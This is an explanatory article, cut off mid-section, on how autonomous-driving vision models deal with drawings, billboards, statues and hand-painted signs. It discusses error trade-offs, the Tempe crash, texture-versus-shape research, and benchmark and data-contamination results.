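# How vision systems for driving handle drawings, paintings and statues of road signs and road users

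## Pictures of signs and people, and what a car should do with them

An automated vehicle finds the signs, vehicles and people around it with cameras, usually backed by other sensors. The computer-vision models that interpret the images are trained mostly on photographs. Streets also contain likenesses of signs and road users, such as a stop sign on a billboard, a family on the side of a bus, a bronze statue outside a library, or a stop sign that a road crew has painted on plywood. Here, a *depiction* is any likeness of a sign or road user that a car meets on the road. A *rendition* is a likeness that is not a photograph, such as a sketch, cartoon, painting, toy or sculpture. A car should respond to some depictions as it would to an official sign or a real road user, and ignore others.

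### From camera image to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic driving system as a chain of modules. Sensors collect raw data, and a localisation module compares the data with a stored map to find the car's position. A perception module then finds the objects in the scene, labels them and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. A planning module uses these forecasts to work out a path and speed, which a control module turns into steering, throttle and braking.

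The robotaxi company Waymo uses cameras to read street signs and traffic lights, radar to track speed, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to record the shape of surfaces (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

The research uses two kinds of vision model. A *classifier* assigns one label to a whole image, such as "stop sign" for a close-up of a red octagon. A *detector* finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each, and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Engineers choose a threshold, and the software drops every box that scores below it. Driving needs detectors because a street scene contains many objects and the planner needs their positions.

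*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists three stages of planning: finding a route to the destination, choosing a behaviour and planning the detailed motion. A stop sign matters mainly at the behaviour stage, which determines whether the car prepares to halt.

A driving system's forecast of how an object will move, and through it the braking, depends on how the system labels the object. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows this, although the victim was a real person rather than a depiction and the system is long out of use. An Uber test vehicle struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night, and the NTSB, the US government's transport accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. The label then switched back and forth between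 "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object, before settling for a while on "bicycle". The software never labelled her a pedestrian. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to work out that she was crossing. It predicted at some moments that she would stay still and at others that she would travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes.

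Newer designs separate the modules less clearly. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a shift to end-to-end systems, in which engineers train one network to turn sensor input into steering and acceleration. They count version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as that company's first. The design in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) falls between modular and end-to-end. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, and a separate layer checks that path. A fully end-to-end car may produce no explicit "stop sign" label, in which case people have to judge from what the car did whether it mistook a billboard for a sign.

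### What it means to lie outside the training data

A vision model learns to recognise stop signs from many labelled images rather than from a written definition. Its makers adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They expect it to do as well on new images because they assume that training and test images are independent draws from the same distribution, which roughly means that the same process produced both. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) state this assumption at the start of *COCO-O*, their paper on detectors. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input breaks the assumption by differing systematically from the training data.

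Artwork is often out of distribution (OOD) because the people who build training sets deliberately exclude it. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues note in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that the makers of ImageNet, a large image collection used to train many classifiers, told their annotators to gather "photos only, no painting, no drawings". Whether an image is OOD depends on the training set, so an oil painting of a dog is OOD for a model trained on such a collection but may not be for one trained on a broad sweep of the web.

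A printed photograph of a pedestrian on the side of a bus is hardly out-of-distribution in appearance, since its pixels look much like those of the pedestrians in the training set. *bAdvertisement* (2022) includes an example in which a standard detector boxed a person in a bus advertisement and labelled the figure a real person, as its training had prepared it to do. A person in a dinosaur costume poses the reverse problem, because the person is real but looks strange. Better recognition of odd-looking things should help a detector find the person in the costume, but by itself it won't stop the detector from labelling the person in the advertisement as real. It could even add false detections if the advertisement shows a cartoon figure that an older detector would have missed.

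### Which depictions count

A driver needs to know how to respond to an object, and its artistic style is a poor guide to that. A car should obey a hand-painted stop sign at roadworks even if it falls short of the official standard, because someone put it there to halt traffic and a car that ignores it may hit the crew. A car should also treat a person in costume like any other person. It should not stop for a stop sign on a billboard, or treat a person in a bus advertisement or a statue beside the road as a pedestrian.

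*3CSim* (Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues, 2024) calls objects whose appearance suggests a function they lack "state anomalies". Its examples, built in a driving simulator, include a video advertisement showing a pedestrian holding a soft drink, a party poster with a traffic light on it, and a billboard reading "Yield - to Fun". These scenarios are for testing, and the paper gives no failure rates for them.

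Every remedy has to deal with the fact that a picture of a person is never a person, while a flat painted object can be a real stop sign. A sensor can usually find a physical difference between a person and a picture of one. Lidar can tell a flat poster from a body, but it has more trouble telling a statue from someone standing still. Tesla's robotaxis, which Nebot and Berrio Perez note rely on cameras alone, have to infer flatness from the images. With stop signs, even paint on plywood can be the real thing. The one on the billboard doesn't count because of its setting and purpose: it belongs to an advertisement and gives no order to passing traffic.

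In an experiment reported in *bAdvertisement*, researchers projected traffic signs on to the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at about 25 km/h with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance camera. The camera detected the projections as real signs. The researchers concluded that it recognised signs by their shape, without using their context. They tested only one older product, and current robotaxis may behave quite differently.

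Simple rules about context can also fail. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026), the state transport department's manual of traffic signs and signals, provides for a STOP/SLOW paddle, an octagon on a rigid handle that a flagger holds up at roadworks. The federal counterpart, FHWA's *MUTCD 2009 Edition*, requires adult crossing guards to use a STOP paddle, and all vehicles must stop when a guard stands in the roadway. A pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it is also carrying a red octagon that moves about and is not on any map. A car programmed to disregard any stop sign on a person would correctly ignore the T-shirt, but it would also ignore the crossing guard's paddle and drive through the school crossing.

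A car could check the signs it sees against a map that lists the signs along each route, as Uber's 2018 maps did. But a sign missing from the map may still be real. Waymo treats its map as one input among several, and gives a temporary stop sign as an example of what the onboard computer has to handle in real time. A map could also record a billboard that confuses the car, which would help until the advertiser changed the poster.

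A statue in the lane, perhaps fallen from a lorry, is not a pedestrian, so the car need not wait for it to move. The car must still avoid hitting it. "Does not count" can only mean that the object has no authority as a sign and will not walk, so the software must still keep it in the scene.

### Two errors and their costs

A car can make two kinds of error with these objects. *False acceptance* is treating a depiction as a real sign or person when the car should ignore it. *False rejection* is ignoring a real person or a valid sign because the person or sign looks unusual.

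| | Car treats it as real | Car does not treat it as real |
|---|---|---|
| **It counts** (hand-painted stop sign at roadworks, flagger's paddle, person in costume) | Correct: the car stops or gives way | False rejection: a missed stop or a struck person |
| **It does not count** (stop sign on a billboard, person in a bus advertisement, roadside statue) | False acceptance: needless braking, perhaps a rear-end collision | Correct: the car drives on, still steering clear of anything solid in its lane |

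Cars have braked needlessly on real roads. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes a Tesla that kept braking for a stop sign on a billboard, and Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made a Tesla stop mid-road with a sign hidden in a digital advertisement. Such braking could cause a rear-end collision when another driver is following closely, though neither case shows how often that happens. Mistaking a picture for the real thing can also have worse effects than a needless stop. In one scenario from Čávojský and colleagues, an advertisement shows a green traffic light and the words "go for sale", and a car that took the light for a real one might drive on when it should wait.

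Hitting a real person is far worse than braking for a picture of one. Let *p* be the probability that a figure is real. Braking is the better choice when *p* times the harm of hitting a person exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of braking needlessly. If the first harm is a thousand times the second, the car should brake whenever *p* is above roughly 0.1%. The thousand is only an illustration, and real planners have gentler options, such as slowing down early. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* notes that behaviour planning often uses probabilistic models for such choices. The calculation still shows why a designer might accept many false alarms to avoid dismissing one real person as a picture. But false alarms can add up, because a poster beside a busy road can trigger the same needless stop in every car that passes.

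Uber's designers worried about false alarms, so they had built in a one-second pause during which the car held back emergency braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. In the Tempe crash, the pause began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left. The operator had been looking down until about a second before impact. According to the NTSB, when the pause began, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits, but braking at once would have made it hit her at a lower speed.

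There is not much time to tell a real figure from a likeness. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, estimate the distance that automatic emergency braking needs as

distance = 2 m + 4 m + *v*²/(2*μg*) + *vt*

where *v* is speed, *μ* the friction of the road, *g* gravity and *t* the processing time. The 2 metres are a margin and the 4 metres run from the car's rear axle to its front. At 30 km/h, with friction of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds of processing, the answer is 22 metres. At 45 mph, the speed limit on the Tempe road, the same formula gives about 84.

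### Why one accuracy figure cannot cover both errors

Suppose a car passes 950 real stop signs and 50 pictures of stop signs on billboards. One system treats them all as real, so it makes 50 needless stops. Another ignores all the pictures, but also ignores 50 of the real signs, so it misses 50 stops it should have made. Both systems are 95% accurate, but the second is less safe.

Specialists in pedestrian detection already measure two kinds of error separately. The *miss rate* is the share of real pedestrians for whom the detector produced no matching box, and the second measure is the number of false positives per image. Lowering the confidence threshold reduces the misses but adds false positives. The usual summary combines the two measures into one number, the geometric mean of the miss rate at nine settings that allow from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image. Feifel and colleagues object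 that this number hides what matters for driving. Missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car is worse than missing one in a distant crowd, and a box in an empty part of the scene is more disruptive than a second box on the same pedestrian. They call boxes in empty parts of the scene "ghost detections" and count them separately.

Under their rule, a box around a figure on a poster would be a ghost detection if no real pedestrian stood nearby and the annotators had not excluded the area. That is an improvement, but the count would not separate posters from shrubs and shadows. A stricter threshold would not necessarily remove the posters, since a sharp photograph of a person may score as high as a real person.

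Benchmarks made of artwork measure how well a system recognizes the objects depicted. On COCO-O, a test set that Mao and colleagues assembled from sketches, cartoons, handicrafts and similar images, a detector scores by drawing a box around a depicted object and giving it the name of the real thing. The standard score for detectors is *mean average precision* (mAP), which combines correct labels, box placement and missed objects; higher is better. ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions from Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the same principle to classifiers. For the plywood sign at roadworks, "stop sign" is most of the right answer. For the billboard, the system must also establish that the sign is not addressed to traffic, which neither benchmark measures. A detector could therefore score higher on COCO-O and brake for more billboards than before.

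*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving systems, makes the more general criticism that detection metrics may be only weakly related to planning.

Researchers take three views of the problem. The first is that models trained on photographs fail on renditions because they rely on surface texture, which a drawing or statue does not share with the real object. The second is that models fail because their training data is too narrow, and that larger and more varied collections close the gap. The third is that a car should recognise a depiction as a depiction and disregard it. The first two views mainly concern false rejection and the third mainly concerns false acceptance, so evidence for one need not count against the others.

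## The view that models trained on photographs fail on drawings because they rely on texture

A photograph of a cat shows the cat's outline and its fur. Vision researchers call the outline *shape* and the look of the fur *texture*, which means a fine pattern that repeats across a surface. A pencil drawing keeps the outline but leaves out the fur, and a bronze cat has metal instead of fur. A model that recognises cats mainly by their fur will fail on both. On the road, the same weakness could cause false rejection, for instance of a person whose costume hides the usual look of skin and clothing.

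This explanation requires texture to be a good guide to what a photograph contains, since otherwise training would not lead a model to rely on it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, give evidence that it is. They tested BagNet-9, a network that classifies an image from squares of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot use how distant squares fit together. On ImageNet photographs, the right label was among its five highest-ranked labels 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a standard network of similar design that can use the whole image. A model can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without using an object's outline.

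### One object's shape with another's texture

Photographs also show shape, so ordinary networks might still rely more on shape than on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image by sliding small filters across it and were the dominant type at the time. They first removed texture by using black silhouettes and drawings of object edges. People recognised these much better than the networks did. But the networks had not been trained on such images, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar in ways other than their lack of texture.

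The researchers designed the *cue-conflict* test to avoid this problem. They used *style transfer*, an algorithm that gives one image the surface look of another, to make 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50's top answer for an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant was "Indian elephant". The images covered 16 categories, including bicycle, car and truck. All four networks had labelled the source images correctly, so wrong answers could not result from a failure to recognise the originals. People in a laboratory saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

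The test's score is the *shape bias*:

shape bias = *N*ₛ / (*N*ₛ + *N*ₜ)

where *N*ₛ is the number of images that a person or network labelled by shape and *N*ₜ the number labelled by texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). The formula leaves out every image for which the answer matched neither the shape nor the texture, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of the images were hard for people and networks alike.

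### Training on stylised photographs

If the preference for texture comes from the training photographs, changing the photographs should change the preference. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. The objects mostly kept their shapes, but their surfaces no longer indicated the label. BagNet-9, trained and tested on these images, included the right label in its top five guesses only 10.0% of the time.

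A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same network trained on photographs. Only the training data had changed, so the preference for texture must have come from the data. This controlled comparison is the best experimental support for the texture view. The network trained on stylised images also had a top-five accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which it had never trained on, while the photograph-trained network had only 16.4% on stylised images.

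With stylised training alone, accuracy on ordinary photographs, counting only the network's first guess, fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Geirhos and colleagues raised it to 76.7% by training on both sets and then tuning the network on the ordinary photographs. They also used this network inside Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The detector's mAP on Pascal VOC, an older benchmark made of photographs, rose from 70.7 to 75.1, accepting any box that overlapped the true one by at least half.

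### How classifiers scored on sketches and renditions

Cue-conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, are artificial and do not occur on the road. Two collections of real artwork let researchers test the same networks on images that people had not made for research.

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 images, 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers searched Google for "sketch of" followed by each class name, kept only black-and-white results, and removed the irrelevant ones by hand. For some classes they found too few images and added flipped or rotated copies to reach 50. AlexNet, trained on photographs, ranked the right label first for 12.0% of the sketches and in its top five for 24.8%.

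Wang and colleagues also tried to stop the network from depending on local clues. They attached small side classifiers that predicted the label from one tiny part of the image at a time, and trained the main network to make those predictions fail while still labelling the whole image correctly. First-guess accuracy on the sketches rose only to 13.1%. Among the mistakes this method corrected, AlexNet had labelled a sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop, which fits the texture view well. It had also labelled a tricycle as a safety pin and a stethoscope as a hook. The researchers suspected that a curved or bent part of the drawing had caused these two mistakes, which look like errors about the shape of a part.

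ImageNet-R, the collection of renditions from Hendrycks and colleagues, is broader. Its 30,000 images cover 200 of ImageNet's classes and include cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos and toys. The researchers took most of them from Flickr. Paid annotators picked out the images that matched their class, and graduate students checked the labels. ResNet-50 mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary photographs in the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

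The same paper compares several ways of reducing that error:

| Network and training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| with ten times as many labelled photographs | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| with speckle noise added to training images | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| with style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |

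AugMix applies random mixtures of simple edits to the training images, such as reducing the number of colour tones. DeepAugment runs each image through a second network that the researchers have deliberately altered, which distorts the image but leaves it recognisable. Hendrycks and colleagues took the gains from these methods as support for the texture explanation, since all of them disrupt natural textures. Adding more ordinary photographs barely helped. Pretraining on Instagram images, which include artwork, helped a great deal, and that result fits the second view.

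The gains are small, however, which is a problem for the texture view. Style transfer narrowed the gap between the two error rates by about 11%, from 56.0 points to 49.6. This may be because stylised training weakens the reliance on texture without ending it, since even the ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 81% still went by texture in 19% of the scored images. But DeepAugment and AugMix together narrowed the gap more, to 45.2 points, even though style transfer targets texture most directly. Perhaps a network benefits from varied training images, whichever property varies.

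### How detectors scored on COCO-O

The main evidence on detectors is COCO-O, a test set by Mao and colleagues for models trained on COCO. COCO is a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes, with labelled boxes around objects in 80 classes. COCO-O has 6,782 images from the web, with 26,624 boxes in the same 80 classes, and covers six domains: weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The handmade objects domain is the closest to statues because it includes sculptures, along with origami and toys, but the paper gives no separate score for sculptures.

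The table shows results for Faster R-CNN with two *backbones*, ResNet-50 and the newer PVTv2-B2. A backbone is the part of a detector that turns the image into features, and engineers usually train it first as an ImageNet classifier. PVTv2-B2 is based on transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other.

| Test images | mAP with ResNet-50 | mAP with PVTv2-B2 |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 37.4 | 45.6 |
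| Weather | 25.1 | 37.8 |
| Paintings | 23.3 | 35.9 |
| Handmade objects | 16.3 | 24.0 |
| Cartoons | 13.9 | 22.1 |
| Tattoos | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| Sketches | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Average of the six domains | 16.4 | 24.9 |

With ResNet-50, the average falls by about 56% from the COCO score. This understates the drop on renditions, because the average includes the weather domain, which consists of ordinary objects in rain, snow and fog. The mean of the other five domains is 14.7, about 61% below the COCO score. With PVTv2-B2, the corresponding mean is 22.3, a drop of about 51%.

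Mao and colleagues ranked the domains in advance by how much detail the images keep, from weather at the top to sketches at the bottom. The ResNet-50 scores fall in the same order. The texture view predicts this, but so does any view on which missing detail lowers scores, because the ranking combined texture with colour and shape. The domains also differ in content. Paintings have about five labelled objects per image and tattoos fewer than two, and tattoos bend with the body.

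In the sample images that Mao and colleagues examined at a confidence threshold of 0.5, Faster R-CNN missed most of the objects. Two other detectors, DETR and YOLOX-S, found more but also produced wrong labels and put boxes in meaningless places. In a car, the first kind of failure would cause the system to wrongly reject objects, while the second might cause it to detect objects that aren't there.

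### Effective robustness

Detectors that do better on COCO also tend to do better on COCO-O, so a high COCO-O score may reflect a good detector in general and nothing special about its handling of artwork. *Effective robustness* separates the two. Mao and colleagues took a set of classic detectors, fitted a straight line relating their COCO-O scores to their COCO scores, and found a slope of 0.45. Effective robustness is the distance of a detector's COCO-O score above or below that line:

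effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

For Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, the line predicts a score of 0.45 × 37.4 = 16.83. The actual score is 16.4, so the effective robustness is −0.43. (The paper reports −0.41, presumably because it used unrounded scores.) With PVTv2-B2, the predicted score is 20.5 and the actual score is 24.9, so the effective robustness is about +4.4.

An effective robustness near zero means that a detector keeps only about 45% of its COCO score on COCO-O, as is typical of the classic detectors, so it can still do badly on artwork. DETR did worse than typical, with an effective robustness of −1.82. It scored 42.0 on COCO, well above the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN, but 17.1 on COCO-O. Among detectors trained only on the standard photograph collections, ViTDet-H had the highest effective robustness, at about +7.9, but its score still fell by some 42%,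 from 58.7 on COCO to about 34 on COCO-O. Detectors trained on much larger collections did better.

### Which design choices helped

Besides its backbone, a detector like Faster R-CNN has a *neck*, which combines features from different scales, and a *head*, which predicts the boxes and labels. Mao and colleagues replaced one part at a time. Different necks gave COCO-O scores between 15.1 and 16.8, and four alternative heads gave between 17.2 and 18.6. Changing the backbone from ResNet-50 to PVTv2-B2 raised the score by 8.5 points. This fits the texture view, since the backbone determines which features the rest of the detector can use. But PVTv2-B2 is also better at photographs, and the comparison did not measure how much either backbone used texture.

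Style transfer gives more direct evidence. Training Faster R-CNN with stylised photographs raised its COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4 and lowered its COCO score by 0.7 points. The detector had scored 21 points lower on COCO-O than on COCO, so the training recovered about a fifth of the loss. That is a good result for a method that needs no new photographs or labels, but it leaves most of the loss unexplained.

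Other kinds of augmentation also helped. YOLOX-S trains on images altered in several ways, including MixUp, which blends pairs of images. When Mao and colleagues retrained the detector without MixUp, its COCO-O score fell from 19.8 to 17.7. MixUp does not target texture, so this result, like the one for DeepAugment and AugMix, suggests that varied training images help for more than one reason.

### Signs and road users in these benchmarks

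COCO's classes include stop sign, traffic light, person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus and truck. COCO-O uses all of them, and its images were collected with search phrases such as "sketch stop sign" and "sketch person traffic light". Stop sign is the only traffic-sign class, so COCO-O does not test yield or speed-limit signs. DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and other images that researchers use to study how well models transfer between styles, also has a stop-sign class. ImageNet-R has classes for vehicles such as ambulance, fire engine, school bus, pickup truck and jeep, but none for traffic signs, traffic lights or pedestrians. Its only classes for people are baseball player and scuba diver.

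Mao and colleagues publish scores for each domain but not for each class, in the paper or its supplement. The score for sketched stop signs could therefore be much better or worse than the average of 9.8 on sketches. In individual examples shown in the paper, most of the detectors missed characters from the cartoons *The Powerpuff Girls* and *Dora the Explorer*, which COCO-O counts as persons. A car could safely miss such a figure on a billboard, but missing a real person dressed as one of the characters would be dangerous. COCO-O does not measure how often that would happen, because its cartoon domain consists of animation.

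New labels may allow a more direct test. *Sketch-Omni* (2026) adds 11,674 boxes to 2,907 sketches of scenes from COCO photographs. It also adds five labels to COCO's 80, including "road sign".

### Newer evidence on whether texture is the cause

The benchmark scores above date from 2019 to 2023, and many are for even older networks. Comparable scores from 2025 or 2026 for models trained only on photographs are hard to find. Recent research has focused on why such models fail on drawings, and it has considerably weakened the case that reliance on texture is the cause.

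Part of the criticism concerns the cue-conflict test itself. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that many of its images do not show both objects clearly. In one, an elephant's texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable. When they asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

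Kim and colleagues also object to the shape-bias formula. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the second is far better at both. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs answer with any of their labels, the networks averaged 4% correct on shape and 21% on texture, which gives a shape bias of 16%. With the restricted list of labels that the test normally uses, the averages were 20% and 30%, which gives a shape bias of 40%. The networks did better on texture in both cases, but the preference was much stronger when any label was allowed.

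Researchers still use the measure. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) applies the same formula to models trained on collections of up to 1.5 million photographs, with and without a training regime modelled on human visual development. If Kim and colleagues are right, a rise in shape bias from such a regime needs checking, because the ratio also rises when a model gets worse at recognising texture without getting better at recognising shape.

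Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one property of a photograph at a time, instead of setting shape against texture, and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. To weaken overall shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. For local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, they used a 6 by 6 grid. Twenty people and a range of networks labelled the altered images. The figures below give the accuracy of each person or network as a share of their accuracy on the original photographs.

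| | Texture smoothed | Overall shape shuffled | Local shape shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76% | 80% | 22% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed and nearly three-quarters when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind depend mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test wrongly counted this as reliance on texture. They point out that the repainted images carried over contours and parts of outlines along with the texture, and spread them across the background as well as the object. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

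Their comparison is weakened by the unequal strength of the two treatments. By their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. This must explain some of the difference between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. Still, when Burgert and colleagues weakened two properties at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and worst with only colour, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reliance on texture.

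The older results fit the local-shape account reasonably well. It explains why AlexNet took the tricycle for a safety pin. It can also explain why networks trained on photographs fail on drawings, since a cartoonist who replaces eyes, hands and wheels with simple marks changes the parts as well as the surface. It could even explain the collapse on Stylized-ImageNet, if the repainting distorted small contours. The two accounts differ over statues. A realistic bronze keeps the form of a face and hands but has the wrong surface, so a network that relies on local shape should recognise it and one that relies on texture should not. COCO-O's handmade domain cannot settle the question, because it mixes sculptures with toys and origami.

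The accounts also imply different results for hand-painted stop signs. A stop sign is a flat area of one colour with an outline and four letters, so a painter copying one has little texture to get wrong. If texture were the main problem, a model trained on photographs should recognise such copies more easily than drawings of animals. If the problem is local shape, clumsily painted letters could matter more than the plywood they are painted on.

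Whichever account is right, training makes a large difference. The two ResNet-50 networks in the table have the same design, but the one trained with a modern recipe, which uses stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, kept 62% of its accuracy after local shuffling, compared with 28% for the other. Newer designs do not always do better. MobileNetV3, a compact network, kept 22%, and EfficientNet kept 24%. A ResNet-50 result from 2018 is therefore a poor guide to the network in any particular car, even if that network was also trained only on photographs.

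## The view that larger and more varied training data closes the gap

Style transfer and the other augmentations in the last section alter the photographs that a network trains on. A more direct remedy is to train it on many more images, of many more kinds. This produces impressive benchmark scores, but the effects of size and variety are hard to separate, because the cheapest way to collect hundreds of millions of images is to take them from the web, which is full of drawings. A driving company could fix the problem with more road footage if size is what matters, but more footage of ordinary traffic won't help much if the images need to be more varied.

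### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known early *vision-language model*, meaning a model trained on images paired with text. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch.

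To classify an image, a user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a bus", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. The measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

similarity(*I*, *T*) = *f*(*I*) · *g*(*T*) / (‖*f*(*I*)‖ ‖*g*(*T*)‖)

where *f*(*I*) is the embedding of the image and *g*(*T*) that of the text. Nobody has to label the training images by hand, because the captions come with them, so the training set can run to hundreds of millions of pairs.

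CLIP did much better on renditions than earlier models had. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that many researchers took this as a sign that CLIP could handle styles it had never seen, and tests that interpretation.

### The case for more data

Pretraining on Instagram images gave one of the first large gains. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, mislabelled 57.5% of the renditions in ImageNet-R when trained on ImageNet alone, but 24.2% when first trained on about a thousand times as much data from Instagram. DeepAugment and AugMix, the best augmentation methods, reduced the same network's error rate only to 47.9%.

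Detectors show a similar pattern. Mao and colleagues tested 53 strong detectors on COCO-O, and those trained on additional data ranked highest. The table compares a few of them with detectors trained only on the standard photograph collections.

| Detector | Additional data | COCO mAP | COCO-O mAP | Effective robustness | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | yes | 64.2 | 57.8 | +28.9 | 0.8 |
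| DETA | yes | 62.9 | 48.5 | +20.2 | 1.2 |
| GLIP-L | yes | 51.4 | 48.0 | +24.9 | 0.5 |
| ViTDet-H | no | 58.7 | 34.3 | +7.9 | 4.8 |
| YOLOv7 | no | 51.2 | 29.0 | +6.0 | 161 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | no | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 | 21.4 |

EVA kept 90% of its COCO score and GLIP-L kept 93%, whereas the three detectors without additional data all kept less than 60%. GLIP-L, which was pretrained on images paired with text as CLIP was, is the stronger evidence because good general detection can't explain its result. It ranked only 25th of the 53 detectors on ordinary photographs but third on COCO-O. DyHead, which has the same type of backbone, scored 4.8 points higher than GLIP-L on COCO but 12.7 points lower on COCO-O.

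These are scores from 2023, and newer detectors may well do better. Like the earlier COCO-O averages, they include the weather domain.

The speeds in the last column matter for driving. At 0.8 images per second, a car travelling at 45 mph covers about 25 metres between processed images. With YOLOv7 it would cover about 12 centimetres, but YOLOv7 lost 43% of its score on COCO-O. The speeds depend on the researchers' hardware, and engineers can train a small, fast network to imitate a large one. They would have to test separately whether the small network keeps the large one's robustness.

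The ranking also doesn't separate the effect of data from the effect of the model, because EVA has both a very large network and a very large training set. When Mao and colleagues kept the detector the same and changed only the pretraining, the gains were much smaller. Faster R-CNN scored 16.1 on COCO-O with no pretraining and 16.4 with a backbone pretrained on the usual ImageNet photographs. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of the same collection, gave 18.7, and pretraining the whole detector on Objects365, another large detection dataset, gave 19.3. But a better training procedure on the usual ImageNet photographs gave 19.0, about the same improvement as the extra data.

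### Had the models already seen artwork?

Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell, without looking at the training images, whether ImageNet-R was out of distribution for the network trained on Instagram images. Artistic renditions are common on Instagram, and they had no reason to think that the training set excluded them, as ImageNet does. Mao and colleagues similarly warned that the leading detectors on COCO-O may have been trained on such images.

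A training set can overlap with a test in two ways. *Sample contamination* means the training set contains copies, or near copies, of the test images. *Domain contamination* means it contains other images in the same style, such as sketches of different dogs when the test consists of sketches. Domain contamination can account for a model's score even if none of the test images were in the training set.

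In 2023, Mayilvahanan and several of the same co-authors removed the images most similar to the test images from CLIP's training data. CLIP still did well on renditions, which misled researchers into thinking that it generalised. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues later re-examined the pruned collection with better tools, they found that at least 6.4% of it, about 12 million images, still consisted of renditions.

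### Sorting the web into photographs and renditions

To test the effect of domain contamination, the researchers needed a web-scale image collection with almost no artwork. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, and removed near duplicates, which left just under 200 million.

They then labelled 19,000 random images from this collection by hand, along with 1,000 from each of twelve benchmark test sets. The labels were *natural*, *rendition* and *ambiguous*, based mainly on texture. Images that preserved fine texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. One person did most of the labelling, at 750 to 1,000 images an hour. Two others relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority verdict matched the original label for 93% of them.

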